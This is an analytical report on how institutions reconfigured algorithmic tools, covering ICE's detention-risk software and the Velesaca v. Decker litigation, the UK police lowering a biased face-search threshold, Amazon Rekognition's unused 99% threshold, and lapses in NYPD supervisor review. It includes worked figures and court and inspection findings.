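In 2016, ICE released 42% of the people the tool rated low on both scores. In the first five months of 2017, it released only 20% of the 155 people with those ratings, although the tool still recommended release for 148 of them. After 5 June it released 2%. Slightly more than half of the fall came before ICE changed the software. Hausman told the court that the change in the tool's recommendations had triggered the change in New York's decisions, but these figures suggest it was only part of the cause.

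The software change still mattered. In earlier years, how often officers objected had gone down as well as up, but once ICE removed the recommendation, the stricter practice could continue without anyone having to defend it in each case. The new version also applied in every ICE office, including any where officers had not yet become stricter. Most plausibly, officers in New York began the shift and the software change completed it, while elsewhere the software change may have accounted for more of the shift.

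The table also reflects the new flight-risk scores. The tool rated 15% of New York cases low on both scores in early 2017, but less than 5% in the rest of the year. A change in who ICE arrested probably doesn't explain the drop, because Kelly's instructions had brought more low-risk people into custody. Lawyers for the detainees argued in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* that the new version gave many people a high risk rating regardless of how long they had lived in the country. If they were right, the 89 people still rated low on both scores after 5 June had passed a stricter test than the 155 before them, yet ICE detained nearly all of the 89.

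In 2018 the tool made no recommendation in 144 of the 163 lowest-risk cases and left the decision to a supervisor. ICE released only five of the 163. Supervisors made nearly all of the decisions to detain without contradicting the tool. Two years earlier, it would have recommended release for most such people.

### How the change became public

The public learned of the new version in June 2018, a year after ICE introduced it, when Reuters reported that ICE had removed "release" from the tool. In the report, ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke confirmed the removal but said that staff could override the tool (quoted in Singer-Vine, 2018, a journalist's records request to ICE two months later). This was accurate, but staff rarely did so.

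The Department of Homeland Security said it was following the president's order on border security, which explains the purpose of the change but not its timing. Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018) reports that the department said it removed the release recommendation when the order was announced, in January 2017. But in New York the tool kept recommending release for more than four months after that.

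Another part of the official account is harder to reconcile with the records. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a 2018 statement that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility. The New York records contain no bond recommendation after 13 February 2015, when the Obama administration's last major rewrite took effect. The New York office had offered bond to five people in the two and a half years before the statement, yet a reader could reasonably have concluded from it that low-risk people still had a good chance of bond.

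Reports at the time could show that detention was rising, but not why. Koulish and Evans note that the rate of detention of people with no criminal history tripled after ICE removed the release recommendation. But ICE was also arresting far more such people, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the arrests, researchers needed individual decisions with their dates, ratings and recommendations.

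### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In July 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records about the tool and its custody decisions. ICE denied the request, and the NYCLU had to sue to get the data. In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed a class action on behalf of people ICE's New York office had arrested. The first two named plaintiffs, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Carlo Uzategui Navarro, were in a county jail north of the city at the time.

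The plaintiffs alleged that since 2017 the office had followed a "no-release policy". The law lets ICE detain many people while their deportation cases proceed, but requires it to consider each person individually. According to the lawsuit, the office was instead detaining almost everyone. ICE denied ever having such a policy.

The plaintiffs' main evidence was a comparison of outcomes before and after 5 June 2017. From January 2013 until that date, the office released about 16% of people and offered bond to another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and offered bond to fewer than 0.1%. Among the lowest-risk people, the share released or offered bond fell from about 47% to 4%, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022).

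These averages are correct, but they make the 2017 change look larger than it was. Much of the fall came in 2015, when releases dropped from 26% to 6% and offers of bond from 14% to 2%. By 2016, the office had almost stopped offering bond. The new scoring rules were probably one cause of the 2015 drop. Another may have been the Obama administration's narrower enforcement priorities, because the office's caseload halved that year and the people it still arrested may have been harder to release.

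Comparing 2016 with 2018 is fairer to ICE but still supports the plaintiffs. The overall release rate fell from about 6% to 1%, and the rate for the lowest-risk people fell from 42% to 3%. The Intercept (2020) quotes the complaint's argument that the overall rate should have risen after 2017, because more of the people ICE arrested qualified for release.

The law required ICE to detain some of these people, but in 2018 the office also denied release in 1,854 cases that it had not marked as mandatory detention. Even if all 46 people it released or offered bond that year were people it was free to release, it detained about 98% of that group.

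On 31 March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal district court in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction for the whole class. By the plaintiffs' account, it required ICE to return to the policies and practices it had followed before mid-2017. Eight months later ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool, and the plaintiffs asked the judge to order it to restore the previous version. The ACLU reports that Judith Almodovar, an acting manager at the New York office, testified that the office had not changed any substantive policy or practice on custody decisions to comply with the injunction.

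### A settlement that left the software alone

The two sides settled in March 2022, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. Most of the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) applied only to the New York office, for three years. The office agreed not to adopt a blanket no-release policy. It would decide each case individually within 48 hours of arrest, except in emergencies, and consider disabilities and how much bond a person could afford. Officers would record their main reasons on a worksheet. The plaintiffs' lawyers would get the worksheets every month and, every quarter, the tool's scores and recommendations along with the officers' responses and final decisions.

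ICE had to tell its New York officers that the tool, "as currently programmed", could recommend only detention or a supervisor's decision, and remind them that release and bond were always available. It did not have to restore "release" as a recommendation. The parties relied on officers to correct for a setting that ICE could have changed. This was a weak remedy because supervisors in the same office had detained almost everyone the tool left to their discretion.

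The settlement also left ICE free to change the tool again. ICE had to notify the plaintiffs' lawyers if a change removed a data field from their quarterly reports, but not if it altered the points or thresholds used to calculate those fields. For example, if ICE made long residence count for less in the flight-risk score, the reports would still contain a flight-risk score. The lawyers might notice the scores shift, but they would have to work out the cause themselves.

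The reports did allow them to check the results. In March 2025 they filed a motion alleging that ICE had breached the agreement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they told the court that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office had detained 99.8% of people, released one and offered bond to nobody. Those figures imply a total of roughly 500 people.

Joe Biden was president for more than 12 of those 14 months, so Trump's return to office cannot explain the near-total detention. The practice the plaintiffs traced to 2017 had continued after a change of government, an injunction and a settlement. We cannot tell from the figures how many of these people a careful officer would have released, since ICE may have been arresting people with more serious records. But a release rate this close to zero makes it unlikely that officers were genuinely considering each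 case.

Hellerstein agreed with the plaintiffs on 7 August 2025. The judge found that the New York office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" since the settlement, Newsday reports. From March 2022 to February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and offered bond to 0.4%, an even lower release rate than in the period that led to the lawsuit. The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The order also extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

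It is unclear whether ICE has complied since. The settlement doesn't guarantee anyone's release or let the court review an officer's decision in an individual case, although the worksheets can serve as evidence of a breach. Anne Venhuizen, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear".

### When the law decides before the score

A month before that ruling, ICE had adopted a policy that could make the tool's settings irrelevant for many people. On 8 July 2025 its acting director, Todd Lyons, told staff that a different section of immigration law governed the detention of "applicants for admission". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* reports that ICE now considered detention mandatory for people who had entered the country without inspection, even if they had lived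 there for years. These people could not ask an immigration judge for bond, and ICE could release them only on parole, a special permission. In September the Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedents for immigration judges, endorsed this interpretation.

The tool checks for mandatory detention first. If ICE applies the new interpretation, a person who entered unlawfully 20 years ago and has no criminal record gets the same result as someone with a high danger score. Restoring "release" to the matrix would not help that person. The interpretation could also exclude people from the New York settlement, which covers only those ICE detains under the section that allows bond. The tool would matter mainly for people who entered lawfully and then lost their right to stay, for example by overstaying a visa.

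It is not clear whether ICE still uses the tool in 2026. The New York office was still using it when the parties settled in 2022, and the settlement did not require ICE to keep it.

Detainees have found the 2025 policy much easier to challenge than the 2017 software change, because ICE applied it openly as a legal argument in their cases. By early January 2026, more than 300 federal judges had ruled against the policy in over 1,600 cases, according to a Politico count cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The public took a year to find out about the 2017 change, and it was almost three years before a judge ordered ICE to reverse it.

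The federal appeals court that covers New York rejected the new policy on 28 April 2026 (Montoya-Galvez, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*, CBS News, 2026). On 1 October the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the policy is lawful (*Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices*, Roll Call, 2026). If the government wins, ICE will not need a risk score to detain most people who entered without inspection. If it loses, ICE will again have to decide whether each of them is dangerous or likely to flee, and any tool it uses for that could still be unable to recommend release.

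## British police face searches: a threshold raised to reduce bias, then lowered

In September 2024 British police chiefs raised the threshold on their national face-search system, after tests found that it was more likely to suggest the wrong person when officers searched for women, Black people or anyone aged 40 or under. They lowered it again the next month. Wilding and Boffey, who had seen internal police documents, made this public in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Unlike ICE, which could produce no data to support its scores, the police had a laboratory's measurements of the bias, but the known case for lowering the threshold rests on much cruder figures.

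### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search starts with a "probe image" of someone the police cannot name, often a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. A trained operator uses it to search the Police National Database, an intelligence system shared by police forces across the UK. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, supplies the system. According to its *Summary* (2025) of the tests, the database holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month.

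The software, made by Cognitec, scores photographs in the database for their similarity to the probe. Two settings determine what the operator sees. One limits the number of photographs on the candidate list, and the other, the threshold, sets the minimum score for inclusion. If no photograph reaches the threshold, the list is empty. Otherwise the operator compares the faces by eye and sends any likely match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again. Police are supposed to treat the result as intelligence and not as evidence, which means finding something else that links the person to the crime before they act.

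Some of the people police search for have never been in custody, so the database has no photograph of them. The search should then return no one, and any candidate it does return is a false positive. The people at risk of being misidentified are those in the database who look like the person in the CCTV still.

Every force uses the same threshold. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the Home Office said that a chief constable sets it on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office gives no guidance on what the threshold should be.

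### The laboratory's results

The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, among about 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs were divided evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. The volunteers' pictures included custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies.

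In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the volunteer first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's photograph out, so anyone the software returned was a false positive. The software ranks some face first even when the volunteer's is missing, and only a threshold can keep that face off the list.

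The hit rate in the table is the share of searches for a volunteer in the database that found that person. The other columns give the false-positive rate, the share of searches for a volunteer not in the database that returned somebody else.

| Threshold | Hit rate, all | False positives, all | White women | White men | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
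| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The differences between White volunteers and the other two groups were far too large to be due to chance. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

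Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. This matches the results at a threshold of 0.8, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the 0.1% rate for White women represents about one error in roughly 800 searches. At 0.75, where there are enough errors for a more reliable comparison, the rate for Black women is 12 times as high. Lowering the threshold further reduces the ratio but increases the difference in percentage points. At 0.7, nearly three-quarters of searches for an absent Black woman returned someone else, compared with about one in seven for White women.

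A high threshold also produces unequal results. At 0.9 the software returned no false matches, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian volunteers. A missed match sets back an investigation and perhaps a victim's chance of justice, while a false match can send the police to an innocent person's home.

The laboratory also estimated who the false candidates would be if the people police searched for matched the ethnic and sex breakdown of arrests. Asian and Black people would be the subjects of about 18% of searches, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would make up 56% of the top-ranked false candidates. That share would probably be lower in practice, because Asian and Black faces made up two-thirds of the test database and are unlikely to make up as much of the real one.

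Two other features of the test make it a poor guide to how often real searches go wrong, though it is better evidence that the software treats groups differently. The police search about 100 times as many photographs, and each extra face adds a chance of a false match. Their probe images are also often worse than the volunteers' sharp, mostly well-posed pictures, which tends to lower the scores of true matches. The laboratory warned that the police might need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images.

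### One month at the higher threshold

The Home Office had the first findings well before the police acted. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) dates them to March 2024. According to another minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025), the testing contracts were signed that same month, so either the first results came very quickly or one of the dates is wrong. In September, police chiefs learned of the bias, and the NPCC ordered a threshold high enough to reduce it significantly.

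Forces soon complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The NPCC reversed its order in October, the same month that ministers first heard about the bias, according to the Home Office. In the internal documents, police chiefs acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. They also wrote that it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and that forces had complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit.

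The reversal meets all four conditions for the most worrying kind of reconfiguration, though the first only narrowly. The higher threshold was a formal safeguard, but the police had adopted it internally and kept it for only about a month. They then lowered it, knowing that this weakened the protection, and did not tell the public. Lowering the threshold restored the forces' earlier setting, so someone in the database was no worse off than in August 2024, but the police now knew about the bias.

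The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they were using, but it was probably 0.8 or less. The Home Office said that at the police's operational setting the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher below that. At thresholds of 0.8 or less, false positives ranged from 5.5% to 51% for Black volunteers and from 0.04% to 11.6% for White volunteers. The Home Office understated those results when it told the public that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

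### How many true matches were lost

A "possible match" is a search that returned at least one candidate, who may be the wrong person. The fall from 56% to 14% therefore does not show that the police lost three-quarters of their successful searches. Here are two invented sets of results for 1,000 searches, both of which fit the police figures.

| | Mostly false candidates | Mostly true matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
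| Searches with a candidate at the lower threshold | 560 | 560 |
| Of these, searches that found the right person | 100 | 400 |
| Searches with a candidate at the higher threshold | 140 | 140 |
| Of these, searches that found the right person | 90 | 120 |
| **True matches lost** | **10** | **280** |
| **Searches that no longer return only wrong people** | **410** | **140** |

In the first case, the police lose ten identifications with the higher threshold but avoid 410 lists of innocent people. In the second, they lose 280 identifications, some of which might have solved serious crimes. A police chief could reasonably keep the higher threshold in the first case and abandon it in the second.

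Scottish figures suggest that few candidates returned by face searches produce a match or lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. If English forces had a similar rate, 1,000 searches would produce about 20 useful results. Even if a higher threshold removed all 20, most of the candidates it removed would be false or useless. The comparison is rough, because the Scottish total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images. A search can also return the right person without the police recognising or pursuing the match.

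A better argument for the police is that their images can be poorer than the laboratory's. On photographs as good as the laboratory's, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 would have lost about two in every hundred true matches and removed nearly all false positives. But with a grainy still of a face half turned away, the right person may score well below 0.85, and a threshold that works for selfies could miss many genuine suspects. So forces may have been right that the new setting was too strict for their work.

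The police could have checked this by taking past searches that led to a confirmed identification and counting how many scored below the higher threshold. They might also have tried a setting between the two, or kept the higher one for minor offences and allowed a lower one for murder and rape. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec said that its later versions were more accurate and much less biased. Although the company was assessing its own product, the claim was worth testing before accepting the old trade-off.

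Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the London force's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The police would answer that failing to identify a violent offender also harms people, including people from the groups that false matches affect most. Nobody can weigh these harms against each other without a count of the matches lost at the higher threshold.

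### Trained staff as the remaining safeguard

When the Home Office published the laboratory's results, it defended the system mainly on the grounds that operators and investigators check every possible match and the software makes no decisions. Police had reissued their training and guidance to keep the bias from influencing investigations. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

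Human review should catch many errors, but it is difficult. The software picks the closest faces out of millions, so even its false candidates tend to look like the person in the probe image. An operator who would never confuse two random strangers may still mistake one of these candidates for that person. Lowering the threshold makes such mistakes more common, especially for groups on whom the software makes more errors.

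His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, examined this safeguard on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches at the government's request and published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators also acted on possible matches without looking for enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found operators submitting blurred images and images with several faces.

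These findings contradict the Home Office's assurance that investigators "always" look for corroboration, though they do not show that human review usually fails. They also came after the police had reissued their training. Inspectors had only just begun planning in January 2026, so the investigators they spoke to should have received that training by then. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, responded that the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately.

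The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the inspection, reports that police did not always log face searches. If nobody records that a search led officers to a suspect, a resulting wrongful arrest may never be counted as a facial recognition error.

At least one wrongful arrest is now public. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but officers took him into custody anyway. The second stage of review is meant to consider this kind of information. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, when he had been the victim of an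 attack. After the second arrest they took another photograph, which Choudhury fears will lead to more false matches.

Inspectors also found that police forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Each one exposes the person pictured to a possible false match, whatever the threshold.

The number of searches is also growing, partly at the inspectorate's urging. In 2025 it told forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). It is unclear whether inspectors knew about the bias then. Forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024 and, according to CaraComp, 291,341 in the year to 31 March 2026. Of the latter, 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% before the threshold was raised. So unless the two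 figures count searches differently, the police had not gone back to the stricter setting.

### What the regulator knew

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the reversal. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the office's regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Keaney referred to "historical bias", although forces were still using the same software. The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

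The ICO also audited individual forces, including Essex's use of live facial recognition and Leicestershire's use of retrospective searches, as described in its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A wider ICO report in August 2026 found mixed compliance among the sampled forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that forces complied less well in retrospective searches than in live ones. The ICO told them to keep clear records, stop holding images longer than necessary, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

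This advice may improve how officers handle a match, but a local audit is a poor way to correct a national threshold. Leicestershire's officers can train their operators and keep better records, but the NPCC chooses the score at which a face appears on the list. A regulator would need to know the national setting, when it last changed and what tests supported it. Essex Police, by contrast, could change its threshold for live facial recognition because it runs that system itself.

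### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on photographs from the same volunteers for its *Idemia NPL Equitability Report* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 the software found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody else, for every group. Idemia uses its own scoring scale, so these thresholds cannot be compared with Cognitec's.

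That is a large improvement on the Cognitec results, because the police could remove the measured bias without losing any matches. But the test has the same limits as before. With blurred images and a database of 19 million faces, the range of thresholds that produces no errors may be much narrower or may not exist. The police would then face the same choice as in 2024, though probably with fewer errors.

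The Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in early 2026 and expected forces to be using it that year. Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC appears to have announced that this has happened, or what the threshold will be. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm police were using was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were still using Cognitec's software at the time of the inspection.

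The Home Office's separate *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests states that the recommended settings will follow the laboratory's evidence and that the Home Office will monitor the service for fairness. It also lets the police consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". Police chiefs could again lower the threshold without telling the public, unless the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which promises legislation and an independent oversight body, leads to stricter rules.

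## Amazon's recommended match threshold and the US police who did not use it

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had no match threshold for its face-search software, unlike the British police chiefs, who raised theirs and then lowered it. Amazon supplied the software and recommended that police accept only matches scoring at least 99%. It cited this advice when critics showed that the software could pick out the wrong people, but police did not have to follow the recommendation.

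### The test on Congress

Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, runs on the company's servers. A customer uploads a collection of photographs, then sends a new picture and asks which faces in the collection resemble it. The customer can set how many faces to return and the threshold, which is the minimum similarity score, out of 100, that a face needs to be returned. If the customer leaves the threshold blank, Rekognition uses 80.

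In July 2018 the ACLU tested the service at that default. It built a collection of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, at a cost of $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. About 39% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. This suggests racial bias, but 28 errors are too few to measure it reliably.

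Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was fine for pictures of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but not for identifying people. It first said it advised police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, wrote on the company's blog that the recommended figure was 99%. He reported that Amazon had searched for members of Congress among more than 850,000 faces at that threshold and found no wrong matches.

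Amazon's result supports its claim that a stricter threshold prevents false matches, but its test counted only false matches, so it didn't measure how many correct matches the stricter threshold would lose. British police chiefs lowered their own threshold after forces complained of losing leads.

The ACLU had run its test at the default match threshold, while Amazon had used the threshold it recommended to customers. Which test better reflected policing depended on the threshold police forces actually used.

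### Why 99% similarity does not mean 99% certainty

The score measures how similar the software rates two faces. People on both sides of this dispute called it "confidence", which makes it sound like the probability that a match is correct. But photos of identical twins might score 99% against each other, and the match would still be wrong.

The probability that a match is correct also depends on how many photographs the police search and how often the person they want is among them. In this invented example, two police forces use the same software at the same threshold, and each runs 1,000 searches of 300,000 photographs. The software finds the right person in 90% of searches where that person is in the collection, and it wrongly returns one in every million other photographs.

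| | First force | Second force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for someone in the collection | 500 | 50 |
| Correct matches | 450 | 45 |
| Wrong matches | 300 | 300 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 60% | 13% |

Both forces could get matches that score 99%, but the second force's matches are far more likely to be wrong because most of the people it searches for have never been photographed. If the first force expanded its collection to three million photographs, it could expect about 3,000 wrong matches, and the share of its matches that are correct would also fall to 13%.

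The same arithmetic explains how the ACLU got so many errors from software that is rarely wrong about any single pair of faces. Its 535 searches involved about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the software made one error in roughly 480,000 comparisons. At that rate, 100 searches of 300,000 photographs each would produce about 63 false matches. The real rate would depend on the photographs.

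### Five faces for every search

The Washington County Sheriff's Office was one of the first police customers for Rekognition, and the best known. In January 2019 it told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. That April, the Washington Post's Drew Harwell reported that deputies had run more than 1,000 searches the previous year against more than 300,000 jail photographs. The software gave them five possible matches for each search, however weak, and did not show them the confidence scores.

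It is not clear how the office had configured this. If its software had left the threshold blank, Amazon's 80% default would still have applied, and a search could have returned fewer than five faces. To guarantee five, the office would have had to set the threshold at or near zero, though it may not have thought of that as setting a threshold.

Without a threshold, a search always returns a ranked list of candidates, even when the person police want isn't in the collection. If deputies search for a thief who has never been in the county jail, they still get photos of the five former inmates who look most like the thief.

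Even when the right person is in the collection, a list of five normally includes four other people, unless the jail has photographed someone more than once. Over 1,000 searches, deputies would therefore see about 4,000 wrong faces if the software found the right person every time, and 5,000 if it never did. Deputies could not see the scores, so they could not tell whether the top face was a close match or a poor one that was still the best of 300,000. A score of 60% would have given them a reason to doubt the match, although even a score of 99% does not prove identity.

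The sheriff's office had a reasonable case for the list. It treated the results as leads and required deputies to find other evidence before making an arrest. When a picture was blurred, a deputy who knew the area might also recognise someone whom a 99% threshold would have left out. Amazon itself said customers almost always used Rekognition to narrow a search before a human made the decision. On that view, it was better to show deputies some wrong faces, which they could dismiss in a few seconds, than to miss the right one and lose a line of inquiry.

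But a wrong face wastes only a few seconds if the deputy rejects it. A ranked list therefore relies entirely on the people reading it to reject wrong matches. A witness shown one of these lookalikes may make the same mistake as the software, and the police may then treat the identification as independent confirmation. Officers can also skip the further investigation. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes wrongful arrests in that city to police who treated candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

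The Washington County case does not meet the second condition for reconfiguration, that a setting or rule of use changed. Amazon presented its 99% threshold as a safeguard, but the office had never adopted it and so did not weaken it. The office also did not hide what it was doing, since it answered a reporter's question directly. Amazon gave the misleading impression by answering the ACLU with a test at 99%, a setting its best-known police customer did not use.

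### What Amazon could see

Amazon was in a better position to notice this than a company that sells software for customers to run on their own computers. Every Rekognition search goes to Amazon's servers, which apply the threshold, so Amazon could have checked a known police customer's settings without looking at anyone's photograph. It is not publicly known whether any of its staff did so.

Amazon doesn't seem to have kept track of which customers were police. Andy Jassy, who then ran its cloud business, told the PBS programme *Frontline* in 2020 that he did not think the company knew how many police departments used its facial recognition. A customer can open an account without explaining what it plans to do, and a police force may also use Rekognition through an app it buys from another company.

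The threshold in a request can also mislead Amazon about how careful a police force is. A careful force might request every match with a similarity score above zero and have its own software discard those below 99, while a careless one might set the threshold at 99 and arrest whoever was the top match. Judging by the settings alone, Amazon would get both forces wrong. To know how well the people in the photographs were protected, it would have had to ask what officers saw on their screens and what they did next.

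### From advice to suspension

Amazon's contract banned customers from breaking the law but did not require police to use the threshold it recommended. In February 2019, a week after the Gizmodo report, Michael Punke, another Amazon executive, repeated the 99% recommendation and called for human review and legislation. He also said Amazon had received no reports of misuse by police in the more than two years it had offered Rekognition. This was consistent with what Washington County had said, because a customer could ignore the safeguard completely without misusing the product in Amazon's sense.

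Amazon had stronger options than recommending a 99% threshold. It could have raised the default, which would have protected people whose local police never looked at the setting, but not people in a county that had chosen to see five faces for every search. It could also have required the 99% threshold in its contracts with police, or had its servers reject police searches set below it. Rejecting those searches would have been the hardest safeguard to evade, but Amazon would first have had to identify its police customers, and police would have lost true matches from poor photographs. Amazon could have allowed exceptions, such as searches for missing children, but it would have had to decide which cases qualified.

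Instead, Amazon announced on 10 June 2020 that it would suspend police use of its facial recognition for one year, to give Congress time to pass rules. The announcement came about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Congress didn't pass any rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension until further notice.

The suspension is narrower than the announcement suggested. Amazon's service terms apply it to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and exempt searches for missing persons. Rekognition also has features that don't compare faces. In January 2024, while Amazon was still citing the suspension, the news site FedScoop reported that a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video. Amazon extended the suspension with no end date, and no law requires it,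 so Amazon can lift it at any time.

Within those limits, the suspension stopped police departments from using Amazon's service, whereas they had been free to ignore the recommended threshold. But it took the tool away from careful departments as well as careless ones, and both could still buy face searches from other companies, whose thresholds Amazon did not control.

### The missing supervisors in New York

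When a face search returns a list of lookalikes, much depends on who checks it. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) requires a second member of the search team to examine a possible match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. In November 2026 a city watchdog's report showed that staff had often skipped the supervisor's approval. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the NYPD ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review.

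The number of unreviewed searches is uncertain. In this account, the department's Intelligence Division ran all 26,000 searches, which would mean about 8,700 went unreviewed. But another CaraComp article, published five days later, attributes the 26,000 to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, and the unreviewed third to the Intelligence Division. If the later article is right, the number depends on how many searches the Intelligence Division ran, and the article's own figure of 8,700 has no clear basis. In either case, the figure counts missing reviews, so it doesn't show how many matches were wrong.

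The inspector general for the NYPD, part of the city's Department of Investigation, released the report on 17 November. It found that the police largely complied with a 2020 city law requiring them to publish policies on their surveillance technology, but that there were gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Police investigators had also used public photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, which department policy forbids. Such a search finds people who look like the celebrity, so even a perfect match would be little evidence of who committed the crime.

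The inspector general's report includes a letter from the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer. In the letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), the society asked for an investigation and alleged that a unit in the Intelligence Division had produced matches after the Facial Identification Section failed to, and had not properly documented its searches. If so, a suspect's protection depended on which unit ran the search, and detectives who got no match from one unit could try the other.

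The letter describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 for public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams is 6 feet 2 and told CBS New York that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. Police held him for two days. His lawyer told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed. A supervisor who checked only whether the two faces looked alike might have approved the match, since the clearest evidence against it was Williams's height. Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years.

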